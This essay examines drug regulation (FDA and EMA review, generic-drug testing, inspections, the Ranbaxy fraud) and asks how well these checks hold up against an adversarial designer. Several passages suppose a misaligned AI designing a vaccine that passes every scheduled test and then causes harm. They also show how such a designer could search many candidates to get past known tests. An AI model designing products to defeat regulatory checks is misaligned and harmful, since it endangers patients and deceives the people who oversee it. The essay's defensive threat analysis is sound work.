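# Drug review against honest error, fraud and an adversarial designer

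## What drug review checks and what it takes on trust

In drug review, a government agency decides whether a medicine or vaccine may be sold, and on what terms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does it in the European Union. Most other countries have their own regulator or rely on one of the large ones. The company or body that develops a product, runs its trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, call this system "approval regulation", in which the state requires a minimum set of experiments and can veto the product depending on the results. A sponsor cannot sell the product until the regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to pay for the experiments.

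The sponsor also carries out the tests. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency's drug center does not test drugs itself, apart from some limited research on standards of quality, safety and effectiveness. Nearly everything a reviewer knows about a new product therefore comes from the party that wants to sell it. This works well when the sponsor is honest and competent, and regulators have learned to cope, with mixed success, when it is neither. But the people who built drug review did not have in mind a designer that wanted the product to do harm and shaped it to pass every test. It is far from clear how much protection their checks would give against one.

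### From the laboratory to the application

The sponsor of a new drug first uses laboratory and animal studies to learn how it works and whether it looks safe enough to give to a person. The FDA can inspect the laboratories, but its reviewers mostly see the sponsor's reports.

To begin testing a drug in people, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI, the application includes the study design, the animal data, the lead investigator's qualifications and the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that protects trial participants. The FDA then has 30 days to put the plan on hold. If it doesn't, the trial can generally go ahead, often on the basis of the file alone.

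Trials before approval usually come in three phases. Phase 1 tests the product in a few dozen people, mostly to find a tolerable dose and catch gross harm. Phase 2 tests it in perhaps a few hundred and gives a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, though vaccine trials can involve tens of thousands. The sponsor pays for all three phases, chooses the clinics and collects the data, often through contractors.

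The FDA has a say in the trial's design. Its staff and the sponsor agree on the endpoint, the outcome that the investigators will measure. Sometimes this is a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for something slower to observe. Agreeing in advance stops the sponsor from searching the results afterwards for a flattering outcome. It also means that the sponsor's side knows what the investigators will measure before the first patient enrols.

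After the trials, the sponsor sends the FDA a new drug application, or a biologics license application for a vaccine. The application contains the trial results, a description of the manufacturing process and the factories, the quality-control procedures and the proposed label. Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy group, puts the average time from early laboratory discovery to approval at 8.5 years. The FDA's review usually takes only about the last year of that time.

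### What the reviewers do with the data

*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an FDA handbook page archived in 2009, describes how FDA reviewers check a sponsor's conclusions. A medical reviewer may check whether the drug works in a subgroup of patients that the sponsor never analysed separately. The reviewer may also disagree with the sponsor about which patients should count, and retest the sponsor's claim on a different set. If the result changes, the data will probably go to a statistical reviewer next. Pharmacologists and statisticians check the long-term animal studies for signs of cancer in much the same way. Each reviewer writes an evaluation, and a division or office director decides.

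Not every regulator routinely reviews patient-level data. The EMA can request it at any time, but according to Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*, it set up a two-year pilot with volunteer companies to find out whether reviewing it would improve evaluations.

Reanalysis is a good check on bad inference. A sponsor that dropped patients with unfavourable results, or chose a statistical test that favoured its drug, has a fair chance of being caught. But the reviewers start from the sponsor's dataset. They cannot recover measurements that nobody took, and records of invented patients look much like those of real ones. The FDA also convenes advisory committees of outside experts, whose advice does not bind it. These committees add judgement but little new evidence, because their members prepare from summaries of the same trials.

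Reviewers sometimes work without the full set of trials. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists special mechanisms for products that address an unmet need or a serious disease, including accelerated approval, priority review and a route that uses animal studies as the evidence of effectiveness. The AI Now Institute reports that 60% of new drugs in 2019 used at least one expedited pathway, which can mean an intermediate endpoint or a shorter review.

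### Inspection, batch release and surveillance

During an inspection, the regulator's staff see things that the sponsor has not prepared for them. They visit factories and some trial sites and compare the records with what people did there. Much of the work is checking data integrity, meaning that records are complete, accurate and traceable to what was done. *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the operating agreement that the FDA has followed since 21 October 2026. The agreement covers inspections before approval, after approval, for routine surveillance and for a specific cause. A remote assessment does not satisfy the inspection requirement, but a report from EU, Swiss or British inspectors can.

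Coverage is the weak point of inspection. In 2024 the FDA inspected a third of the nearly 600 manufacturing sites in India, according to ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. The visits have become harder to prepare for because more of them are unannounced. The unannounced share in India was 87% in the year to March 2026, up from 47% the year before, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*.

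Approval covers a product in general, and for most medicines the manufacturer then checks each batch. Two senior FDA officials, Iilun Murphy and Mike Kopcha, write in FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) that manufacturers must generally test batches against FDA-approved specifications, and that safety also depends on inspections and surveillance. The European Union is stricter about imports. ProPublica notes that companies shipping drugs there from India or China must have every batch tested in a laboratory in the EU, though the company still arranges the test.

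Vaccines get closer attention. A manufacturer normally submits samples and test results from each lot to the regulator, which can run its own tests before the lot is released. In Europe, government laboratories routinely do so. It is unusual for a public laboratory to test a product before patients receive it, but these tests check whether the lot matches the approved specification, which describes the sponsor's own product. A lot can match the specification and still have a fault that was in the product from the start.

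Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida, tells its students that complete information about a product's safety is impossible at the time of approval, so surveillance continues once the product is on sale. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report directly. The agency can require new studies or ask for a recall, and the AI Now Institute says as many as a thousand prescription drugs are recalled each year. This evidence starts with patients, so it depends less on the sponsor than the evidence from earlier stages of review. But it arrives only after people have taken the product, and it can be slow. In 2007 Joe Graedon, a pharmacologist who campaigns on drug safety, urged the FDA to look into a generic version of the antidepressant bupropion after patients complained of headaches, anxiety and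 worse. According to ProPublica, the agency announced in 2012, after paying for its own study, that the generic was not equivalent to the brand.

### How few generic drugs the FDA tests

Generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines that make up about 90% of American prescriptions, show how much drug review relies on manufacturers. Pharmacies fill billions of generic prescriptions a year. In December 2025 ProPublica found that the FDA had reported fewer than 650 tests under its quality surveillance programme since 2018, and just over 50 for 2024. The count includes some brand-name drugs, over-the-counter products and ingredients, but excludes tests the agency does not publish and studies it commissions. The agency reported two tests in seven years for metoprolol, a heart drug that about 15 million people take.

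The FDA did not tell ProPublica why it tests so little. Its website describes a "more targeted, risk-based" approach, which selects drugs that have already raised some concern, and adds that most of them meet its standards (about 94% of the tests passed). Janet Woodcock, who led drug safety at the agency for many years, said that the FDA lacked the resources to test more, that the huge majority of drugs are fine, and that quality comes from training and better manufacturing, which random testing can't replace. Debbie Cenziper, one of the ProPublica reporters, relayed another reason in a January 2026 interview with Yang and Corkery of PBS: a small sample captures only a moment in time. Albinus D'Sa, a former deputy director of the FDA's India office, makes the same complaint about inspections. Both seem right, which is a reason to do some testing and some inspection.

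Woodcock's position has some force, since a well-controlled factory makes very similar batches and the FDA could learn little about billions of prescriptions from fifty tests a year. But it is weaker when the manufacturer is dishonest, and some of ProPublica's findings fit poorly with the risk-based account. Sun Pharma recalled its bupropion at least six times from 2016 because the tablets did not dissolve correctly, and the FDA's published results include no test of it. (Douglas Throckmorton, a former deputy director of the FDA's drug center, instead sees the recalls as a sign that manufacturers monitor themselves.) In 2023 the agency barred two factories of another Indian company, Intas, partly because workers had manipulated testing records to hide bad results. It exempted the company's bupropion from the ban, as it sometimes does to avoid shortages, and by the end of 2025 had reported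 one test of the drug, which the drug passed.

ProPublica then paid Valisure, a commercial laboratory, to test 11 samples of three common drugs. The Intas bupropion and one version of metoprolol dissolved more slowly than the brand-name drugs. Intas says its product is safe and equivalent. Eleven samples are too few to show how common such faults are, but two larger efforts give some idea. A University of Kentucky hospital has screened about 350 medications since 2020. About 10% failed the first screening, though some of those later passed a second. In early results, a US Defense Department programme rated 10 to 15% of the drugs it tested as high risk. These rates come from different samples and from standards that differ from the FDA's, so they should not be ranked against each other.

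The FDA's most recent figures look better. In fiscal year 2025 all but one of the 46 drugs it tested passed every test, but for 29 of them it tested only one manufacturer's version, according to a ProPublica follow-up. In November 2026 the agency announced that it would do more testing, using drugs it buys from pharmacies and wholesalers, under the name Enhanced Approach for Sampling and Testing. It has not said how many drugs it will test or how often. *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program* (2026), from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists, raises other points, including how much notice a pharmacy or wholesaler will get. Buying from the shelf is an improvement because the manufacturer no longer picks the sample. But these tests still compare a medicine with its label or with the brand, so a product made exactly as its designer intended would pass.

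### Disasters that nobody intended

The disasters that led to the drug review system help explain why reviewers trust sponsors. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, made with a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the flavour but not the toxicity, and the law at the time did not require more. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

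Thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957, became a common remedy for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide. The drug never reached the general American market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress required sponsors to show through controlled studies that a drug works and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Before then, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

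Massengill was careless and Grünenthal was slow to act on early warnings, but neither wanted to cause harm. Lawmakers responded by requiring sponsors to search more thoroughly for dangers and letting the regulator refuse approval until they had. Sponsors still ran the experiments themselves. This is a sensible way to save effort when the sponsor is honest, because such a sponsor also wants to find a dangerous fault, preferably before spending money on phase 3.

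### Three threat models

In computer security, a threat model describes who or what might cause a failure, what they want, and what they know and can do. Three threat models matter for drug review.

| Threat model | Aim | Knowledge | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A product that works | Does not know about the fault | None needed: chance, ignorance or carelessness is enough |
| Fraud | Usually profit; harm is not the aim | Knows that the data or records are false, and may not know whether the product is dangerous | Inventing, altering or hiding data |
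| Adversarial designer | Harm, through a product that passes every test | Knows about the fault and knows what the tests cover | The choice of the product itself, with no need for false data |

The 1937 elixir was an honest error, and so is an unforeseen side effect discovered only after a million people have taken a drug. The manipulated records at Intas and the false data from the generic manufacturer Ranbaxy were fraud. Companies other than the sponsor can also commit fraud. RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin for regulatory professionals, reported in June 2026 that the FDA had warned about outside testing facilities that falsify drug data.

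There is no known case of an adversarial designer, so the example has to be hypothetical. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a new vaccine, and the system proposes one that will pass every scheduled test and then cause a kind of harm that none of the tests covers. The company manufactures the vaccine carefully, runs honest trials and submits accurate records, so an inspector who checks the records finds nothing wrong with them.

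Until recently, regulators had little reason to plan for an adversarial designer. A person could in principle design a drug to cause harm, but would need rare skill, a lot of patience and a wish to injure strangers, and would have to do it in view of colleagues. Researchers now discuss the possibility because AI systems have started to design medical products, including vaccines that have reached human trials, and because some doubt that such systems will always share our aims. They use the term "misaligned AI" for a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The evidence on how AI systems behave doesn't settle how likely that is. If a misaligned AI did design a drug, the designer and the sponsor would no longer be the same party. The sponsor could be honest and competent but entirely mistaken about what it was submitting, and a regulator that gets nearly all its evidence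 from the sponsor would start from the same mistake.

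## Why tests that catch accidents can miss a chosen failure

A regulator that faces only honest errors can get a lot of protection from mediocre tests. Suppose that a product must pass five tests and that each has a miss rate of 10%, so it lets through one harmful product in ten. Suppose also that the tests are independent: a harmful product that slips past one test is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. The miss rates then multiply. One harmful product in ten passes the first test, one in a hundred passes the first two, and one in 100,000 passes all five. If the regulator reviews 100 products a year and ten of them are harmful, it will approve a harmful one about once in 10,000 years. (These are round numbers for illustration, and real drug review almost certainly lets more through.)

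Now suppose that an adversarial designer draws up a million harmful products, works out how each would do on the five tests, and throws away those that would fail. It should expect to have ten left, and when it submits one of them, the product passes. One in 100,000 harmful products can still pass, but this is no longer the chance that a harmful product gets through, because the designer didn't pick the product at random. The figure now determines how many passing designs the designer can expect to choose from.

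If k tests each have a miss rate of m, a designer with N independent candidates can expect N × m^k of them to pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − m^k)^N. With five tests that each miss 10%, a search of a million candidates fails only about once in 22,000 attempts. A search of 100,000 succeeds about 63% of the time, and a search of 10,000 just under 10%. A sixth test with the same miss rate would cut the expected number of passing designs among a million candidates from ten to one, but the designer could get back to ten by searching ten million.

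### What the calculation takes for granted

The argument assumes that the tests are independent and that the designer knows what they are, predicts accurately and can search with little effort. Any of these assumptions could be wrong in practice, and not always in ways that help the regulator.

Assuming that the tests are independent overstates their protection if they share a blind spot. Suppose each test still misses 10% of harmful products, but 1% of harmful products can pass all five because of something the tests have in common. The share that passes everything rises from 1 in 100,000 to slightly more than 1 in 100, and the designer needs only about a hundred candidates to expect a success. But dependence can also help the regulator. If each test missed 10% of harmful products but no two tests missed the same product, every harmful candidate would fail at least one test and the designer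 would find nothing that passes. So a regulator should consider which products a test misses as well as how many.

Keeping a test secret from the designer preserves the test's ordinary miss rate, at least if the designer gets only one try. If the designer knows four of the tests but not the fifth, it can find about 100 candidates in a million that pass the four, but it can't tell which of them would pass the fifth. Whichever one it submits has a 10% chance of passing. With two unknown tests, the chance is 1%. Drug review gets little of this protection, since the sponsor knows most of the tests in advance.

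The effect of accurate prediction is harder to judge. Suppose the designer predicts each test result correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Nine in ten harmful products fail a given test, so the designer wrongly expects 9% of harmful products to pass it and correctly expects another 9% to pass. Only half of the products it expects to pass would therefore do so. Over five tests, its chosen product has a one in 32 chance of passing them all. The same calculation gives the following results for other levels of accuracy.

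| Accuracy of each prediction | Chance that the chosen product passes all five tests |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 70% | about 1 in 2,700 |
| 90% | about 1 in 32 |
| 99% | about 65% |

A designer with 90% accuracy would usually fail, but its chances would still be about 3,000 times better than those of a harmful product chosen at random. It might also be able to try again. Honest products often fail too, so a failure wouldn't look like an attack.

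A designer can search many candidates cheaply only if it can cheaply predict how each would do in the tests. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts a typical phase 1 trial at about $4 million, so nobody can search a million candidates by giving them to people. If the designer can assess a candidate with a dollar's worth of computing, the 100,000 candidates it needs for one expected success cost $100,000. If each needs a $10,000 laboratory experiment, they cost a billion dollars. Many of the candidates may also be close variants of each other, which makes the search less likely to succeed. If a million candidates fall into a thousand families, and each family passes or fails as a whole, the expected number of passes is still ten, but the chance of getting any is only about 1%.

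The calculation also uses a 10% miss rate measured on accidental failures. A miss rate depends on the mix of products tested, and a designer can choose a different mix. If the designer concentrates on kinds of product that each of the five tests misses half the time, one candidate in 32 passes them all, and a million candidates yield about 31,000 usable designs.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

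Computer security engineers have worked with this distinction for decades. A reliable program has to cope with random errors and mistakes, a setting that *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) calls Murphy's computer. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes what happens when an intelligent opponent causes the errors instead.

Anderson and Needham studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages with which computers establish who is at the other end. Experts often got these protocols wrong, even though a protocol typically has only two to five messages. A serious flaw in a protocol from 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol that Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen. They blame the opponent, who can alter messages at will and so produce answers that are "subtly and maliciously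 wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

One of their examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and took the other customer's money. He then taught the trick to others. The PIN check was probably adequate against wear and tear, since random damage to a strip would hardly ever turn one customer's card into a working card for another customer's account, but it was useless against someone who could choose what to write on the strip.

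The encryption worked. The machine correctly confirmed that the PIN was the one on the card, much as an inspector might correctly confirm that an adversarial designer's records are accurate. This seems to be typical. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters, which found that the great majority of security failures came from someone exploiting blunders in design or management.

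An attacker on a network can send many messages and learn from the responses, which is why Anderson and Needham advise designers not to let an opponent use them as an oracle, or source of answers. The comparison with medicines is limited because a drug regulator responds slowly and rarely. But the sponsor does most of the testing, so an adversarial designer with access to the sponsor's laboratories could learn a great deal before the regulator saw anything.

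Drug development evolved to guard against accidents rather than deliberate harm. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* distinguishes safety, which is preventing a product from doing unwanted harm, from security, which is protecting against people who want to cause harm. The essay says drug trials are built for safety and not for cases in which someone uses a drug against others. It is referring to misuse of the finished drug, but a drug designed to cause harm is an even harder case for the same trials.

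### Probabilities for things that somebody chooses

The US government once mistakenly treated chosen failures as random ones, and a panel of scientists pointed out the error. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a computer-based assessment of the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work, and the council's committee published its final report in 2008.

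The department had used an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into a sequence of steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Engineers use event trees to study reactor failures and storm damage. Here, experts also supplied probabilities for the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to attack. The National Research Council called this "a fundamental problem". An intelligent opponent looks at the defences and picks whatever best serves its aims, so the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice rather than take it as an input. The committee added that the department had based its probabilities on past events, even though terrorists look ahead for weaknesses.

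According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a separate article by several committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the department gave each step a very small probability and then multiplied the probabilities together, which made every threat look minor. The September 2001 hijackers chose the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as a weapon. The article argues that experts using this method beforehand would have assigned a small probability to each and judged the risk insignificant.

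This is similar, but not identical, to the mistake of reading 1 in 100,000 as the chance that a designer's product gets through. The department's small numbers were guesses about what an attacker would choose, whereas the miss rates of five drug tests could be accurate and still mislead, because the designer chooses after the tests are in place. The department had objections to the report, whose criticism of event trees was controversial. The committee still recommended event trees for events that really are random.

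*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management* proposes several alternatives in its chapter on remedies, including a three-stage model. The defender first commits to certain defences. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack that does the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever it already has in place. The defender tries to choose the initial defences that make this worst outcome least bad. In drug review, the regulator would set the tests, the designer would choose a product, and the regulator would then rely on surveillance and recalls to limit the harm.

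A set of tests that works better against accidents can work worse against an adversarial designer. Imagine that set A misses one in 1,000 harmful products, and that a missed product injures 100 people on average but 10,000 in the worst case. Set B misses one in 100, and a missed product injures 50 people on average and never more than 100. Against accidents, A is better, with an expected 0.1 injuries per harmful product compared with 0.5 for B, so a regulator with only accident data would choose A. But a designer that can find the worst product each set would let through could injure 10,000 people under A and only 100 under B.

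### Goodhart's law with an opponent

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In drug review, the measure is a product's test results, while the regulator cares about the product's effect on patients.

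*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with a regulator that has a true goal, G, but can observe only a stand-in score, M, and accepts anything that scores at least c. If scores are partly luck, the accepted products will on average be somewhat worse than their scores suggest, even when every sponsor is honest. The link between score and goal may also fail at extreme scores, or because the regulator's own intervention disturbs it. In the adversarial form, another party with a different goal selects first, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards.

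Their simple model has two equations. The regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is anything else that raises the score. For a medicine, G_R would be safety and X whatever makes a product test well without making it safer. The designer selects on M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the designer's own goal, so it favours products that serve its purpose and also have a large X. If X averages zero, M_A has no correlation with G_A across all possible products. Among the products that the regulator accepts, the correlation becomes positive, because a product with a larger X is more likely to pass.

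Suppose the pass mark is 8 and X is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A product with a true safety score of 2 then needs an X of at least 6 to pass. Only about one in 740 such products has that by chance, but the designer submits just those products.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the error in measuring it both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more, a higher threshold on the measure still selects for more of the goal, even though scores become nearly useless for ranking the top products. In another case, extreme errors are common and the largest tend to accompany the lowest values of the goal. The expected value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version of their model, doubling a high threshold cuts that expected value to about a quarter. A regulator in that position would make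 approved products worse on average by raising the pass mark.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that nobody in the system is malicious, and they list adversarial behaviour as future work. A designer that looks for products with high scores and low safety would create the bad case on purpose. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest that combining several measures could help, partly because errors average out. This is good advice for accidental errors, but a designer that knows all the measures can select products that score well on the combination. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to similar dynamics.

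There is little experimental evidence on the adversarial form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which AI systems pursued an imperfect score, but the experimenters did not expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately. They warned that more capable systems might be able to, and that their results might then no longer hold.

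### Whether the worst case proves too much

Tests are still worth paying for. No finite set of tests covers every possible harm, so a designer with perfect foresight and unlimited time will find something that passes. But five tests can be better than none, just as a door lock is useful even though someone with enough skill and time can open it.

The objection is right that passing a fixed set of known tests can't prove a product safe from an unlimited designer. But a designer with limits has to spend resources finding a way past those tests. The National Research Council calls its three-stage model "very conservative" because the defender must prepare for the worst possible attack, and it defends this as good management. The model also limits the attacker's resources, so the attacker can't develop every kind of attack, just as the defender can't put every defence in place. If the attacker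 wants something other than the damage the defender most wants to prevent, the defender does better than the model predicts.

Adding tests can make the designer's search much longer. For each independent test with a 10% miss rate that the regulator adds, the designer must search ten times as many candidates. With ten such tests, the designer would need ten billion candidates to expect one success. The regulator's advantage shrinks if the designer can deal with the tests one at a time. A lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 50 tries. Similarly, if the designer could adjust a product for one test without changing its results on the others, the work for each test would add up instead of multiplying. How far that is possible for a medicine probably varies a lot between products and tests.

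Tests also limit the harm that the designer can choose. With no tests, it could submit the worst of its million candidates. With five, it can submit only the worst of the ten or so that pass. If the tests miss mild and severe harms equally often, those ten are in effect a random sample, and the worst of them will on average be more harmful than about 91% of all the candidates. The survivors should be milder still if the tests are better at catching severe harms, as one would hope. This limit is less reassuring for a vaccine that hundreds of millions of people will take, because a small risk to each of them can add up to many injuries.

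Experience with protocols also suggests that imperfect checks are worth having against a hostile opponent. Anderson and Needham report that a very simple formal method had exposed more flaws than its elaborate successors, and that most of the gains came early. Adding the two parties' names to the messages fixed the seventeen-year-old flaw. Anderson and Needham say their design rules are useful, but don't claim they are necessary or sufficient.

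## Ranbaxy and how regulators catch false data

A test's miss rate matters only if somebody ran the test and reported the result truthfully. Drug regulators have long dealt with companies that didn't, and the best-known case is Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in 2013, almost nine years after a manager at Ranbaxy began to look into the company's data.

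### From an internal inquiry to a guilty plea

Dinesh Thakur joined Ranbaxy in June 2003 as a director in charge of project information. His job included compiling data for the company's applications to the FDA, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, a memo from the law firm Wiley Rein. Between August and November 2004 he reviewed Ranbaxy's range of drugs and, by his account, found rampant falsification of three kinds of data. Formulation data describe what a product contains and how the company makes it. Bioequivalence data show that the body absorbs a generic as fast and as fully as the brand-name drug. Stability data show how long the product keeps its strength and purity in storage. Generic applications rely heavily on all three because the manufacturer doesn't repeat the large trials the brand-name company ran.

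The stability fraud is the best documented, because Ranbaxy later admitted it. To test stability, a company keeps samples in a chamber at a fixed temperature and humidity and measures them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. According to Florence, Luce and colleagues in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, Ranbaxy ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA, and it ran others on a single day when they should have been months apart. It also kept samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator at 4°C, while assuring the FDA that it was following the agreed protocol. Three measurements from one day can't show how a drug changes over six months, and a refrigerated sample is a poor guide to how the drug would keep in a warm warehouse. But a reviewer with only the company's annual report would have seen an ordinary series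 of results with plausible dates.

The evidence on formulation and bioequivalence is weaker. Thakur's lawsuit alleged that Ranbaxy, with senior managers' knowledge, had submitted applications to sell generic HIV drugs with missing or false data. Ranbaxy's settlement of the civil claims does not amount to an admission.

Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005 and contacted the FDA later that year. In February 2006 FDA inspectors found breaches of manufacturing rules at two of the company's factories in India, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. In April 2007 Thakur sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of any money recovered. He argued that Ranbaxy had caused public health programmes to pay for drugs that were not what the company said they were.

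Inspectors returned to Dewas in early 2008, and that September the FDA barred imports of more than 30 drugs from the two factories. In early 2009, according to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013), the agency also stopped reviewing applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib, alleging that the company had falsified data.

In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement that barred it from making drugs at the two factories until they met the manufacturing rules. The company also had to audit its pending applications, withdraw any that contained untrue statements or a pattern of irregular data, and give up a 180-day head start over other generic manufacturers on three products.

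Ranbaxy pleaded guilty on 13 May 2013 to one felony count of selling adulterated drugs, two of failing to file required reports, and four of making false statements to the FDA. (Under American law, a drug is "adulterated" if its manufacturer broke the manufacturing rules, even if the drug itself isn't faulty.) The company agreed to pay $500 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the total.

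### What exposed Ranbaxy, and how long it took

Ranbaxy's employees and consultants knew about the problems before regulators did. Florence and colleagues note that consultants Ranbaxy hired to audit its factories identified the manufacturing and stability-testing failures in 2003 and again in 2005. FDA inspectors recorded violations in 2006, after Thakur contacted the agency.

The FDA inspected the two factories about 15 months after Thakur's inquiry ended and barred their drugs almost four years after it ended. The guilty plea came eight and a half years after the inquiry. The government's civil claims cover conduct from April 2003 to September 2010, so by its own account it may have been paying for substandard drugs for more than seven years.

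An inspector could in principle have discovered the false dates alone, by comparing the annual reports with the laboratory's own logs. But the inspector would have needed a reason to choose that factory, that drug and that log, which an insider can supply. Fraud on this scale also needs many participants, since analysts have to run the tests late and managers have to sign the reports, and any of them might talk. Whistleblowers are probably the best protection that regulators have against a dishonest company, though regulators can't control when they come forward.

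### The policy on untrue statements

When the FDA stopped reviewing the Paonta Sahib applications, it used a policy it had adopted in 1991 after an earlier scandal. In the late 1980s Mylan, a generic manufacturer that suspected the FDA of favouring its rivals, hired private detectives and took their findings to Congress. Investigations then showed that several FDA employees had accepted money from generic companies and that some companies had submitted false data. One of them, Vitarine, had run a bioequivalence study using the brand-name drug in place of its own, so even accurate measurements could not have shown that its own drug was equivalent.

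The FDA normally judges each application on its contents. Under the 1991 policy, usually called the Application Integrity Policy, it can stop the scientific review of a company's pending applications if it finds a pattern of untrue statements or has other strong reasons to distrust the data. The company then has to determine how far the problem spread, usually with an outside auditor, and withdraw whatever it can't support. This makes sense because one invented result lowers confidence in every other result the same people produced, and the company is better placed than the FDA to find the rest. However, the FDA can use the policy only after somebody has found the first falsehood.

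### Complete records and outside laboratories

To make falsehoods easier to find, the FDA requires manufacturers to keep complete data from every laboratory test needed to show that a drug meets its specification. In *Fulijaya Manufacturing SDN. BHD* (2026), a warning letter to a Malaysian manufacturer, the FDA describes an inspector's request for the original data behind tests that the company had run before May 2025. A representative said that the logbooks were not available. The FDA treated the missing records as a violation in themselves and did not need to show that any result was false.

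The rule covers all tests because a laboratory that can discard results can make a reliable test unreliable. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty batch 10% of the time, and errors are independent between runs. If the laboratory runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the batch passes about 65% of the time. The submitted result is genuine, so only the record of the other runs would reveal the problem.

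Many manufacturers send samples to outside laboratories, and the FDA has found poor records there too. *Microbiological Testing & Consulting, LLC* (2026), an FDA letter to a contract laboratory in Illinois, lists details that the laboratory's staff routinely left out of their records, including the sample size, the incubation temperature and the analyst's name. The FDA also warned Eurofins, which has more than 950 laboratories in 57 countries, about one in Pennsylvania. Eurofins admitted that some analysts at that laboratory had recorded results selectively when counting microorganisms. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins' selective recording that 'compromises' data* adds that an inspector saw a microbiologist fail to record results, and that some of the culture plates had cracked or dried out. Eurofins concluded from interviews and a limited review of records that its results were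 valid. The FDA disagreed, because nobody had photographed the plates and the company had already conceded that the records were unreliable.

None of this proves that anyone at these laboratories meant to deceive. The FDA's general warning of June 2026, which RAPS reported, was about the more serious problem of outside facilities that falsify data. But careless and dishonest laboratories can both leave a regulator with a passing result that nobody can check, and the same laboratory may serve dozens of manufacturers.

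### How the FDA inspects a clinical trial

A large clinical trial can have dozens or hundreds of sites, often hospitals or clinics. A clinical investigator, generally a doctor, runs the study at each site. The most detailed public account of how the FDA checks these sites is *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

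The FDA usually chooses which sites to inspect after the sponsor has applied for approval. A software tool ranks the investigators on 23 attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug seemed to work, how many patients had severe side effects or died, and whether anyone has complained. Agency staff then pick generally three to five for each application. Complaints and reports of misconduct can also lead to an inspection. The FDA's drug center receives 600 to 800 of them a year, mostly from institutional review boards.

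At the site, the inspector looks at enrolment and consent documents, talks to the staff and checks whether they followed the trial's protocol. The most important step is to compare the data in the application with the source records, such as hospital charts and laboratory printouts, where the results were first recorded. If the application lists a patient's blood pressure as 120 but the chart shows 150, the inspector has found a discrepancy that no reanalysis of the sponsor's dataset could reveal.

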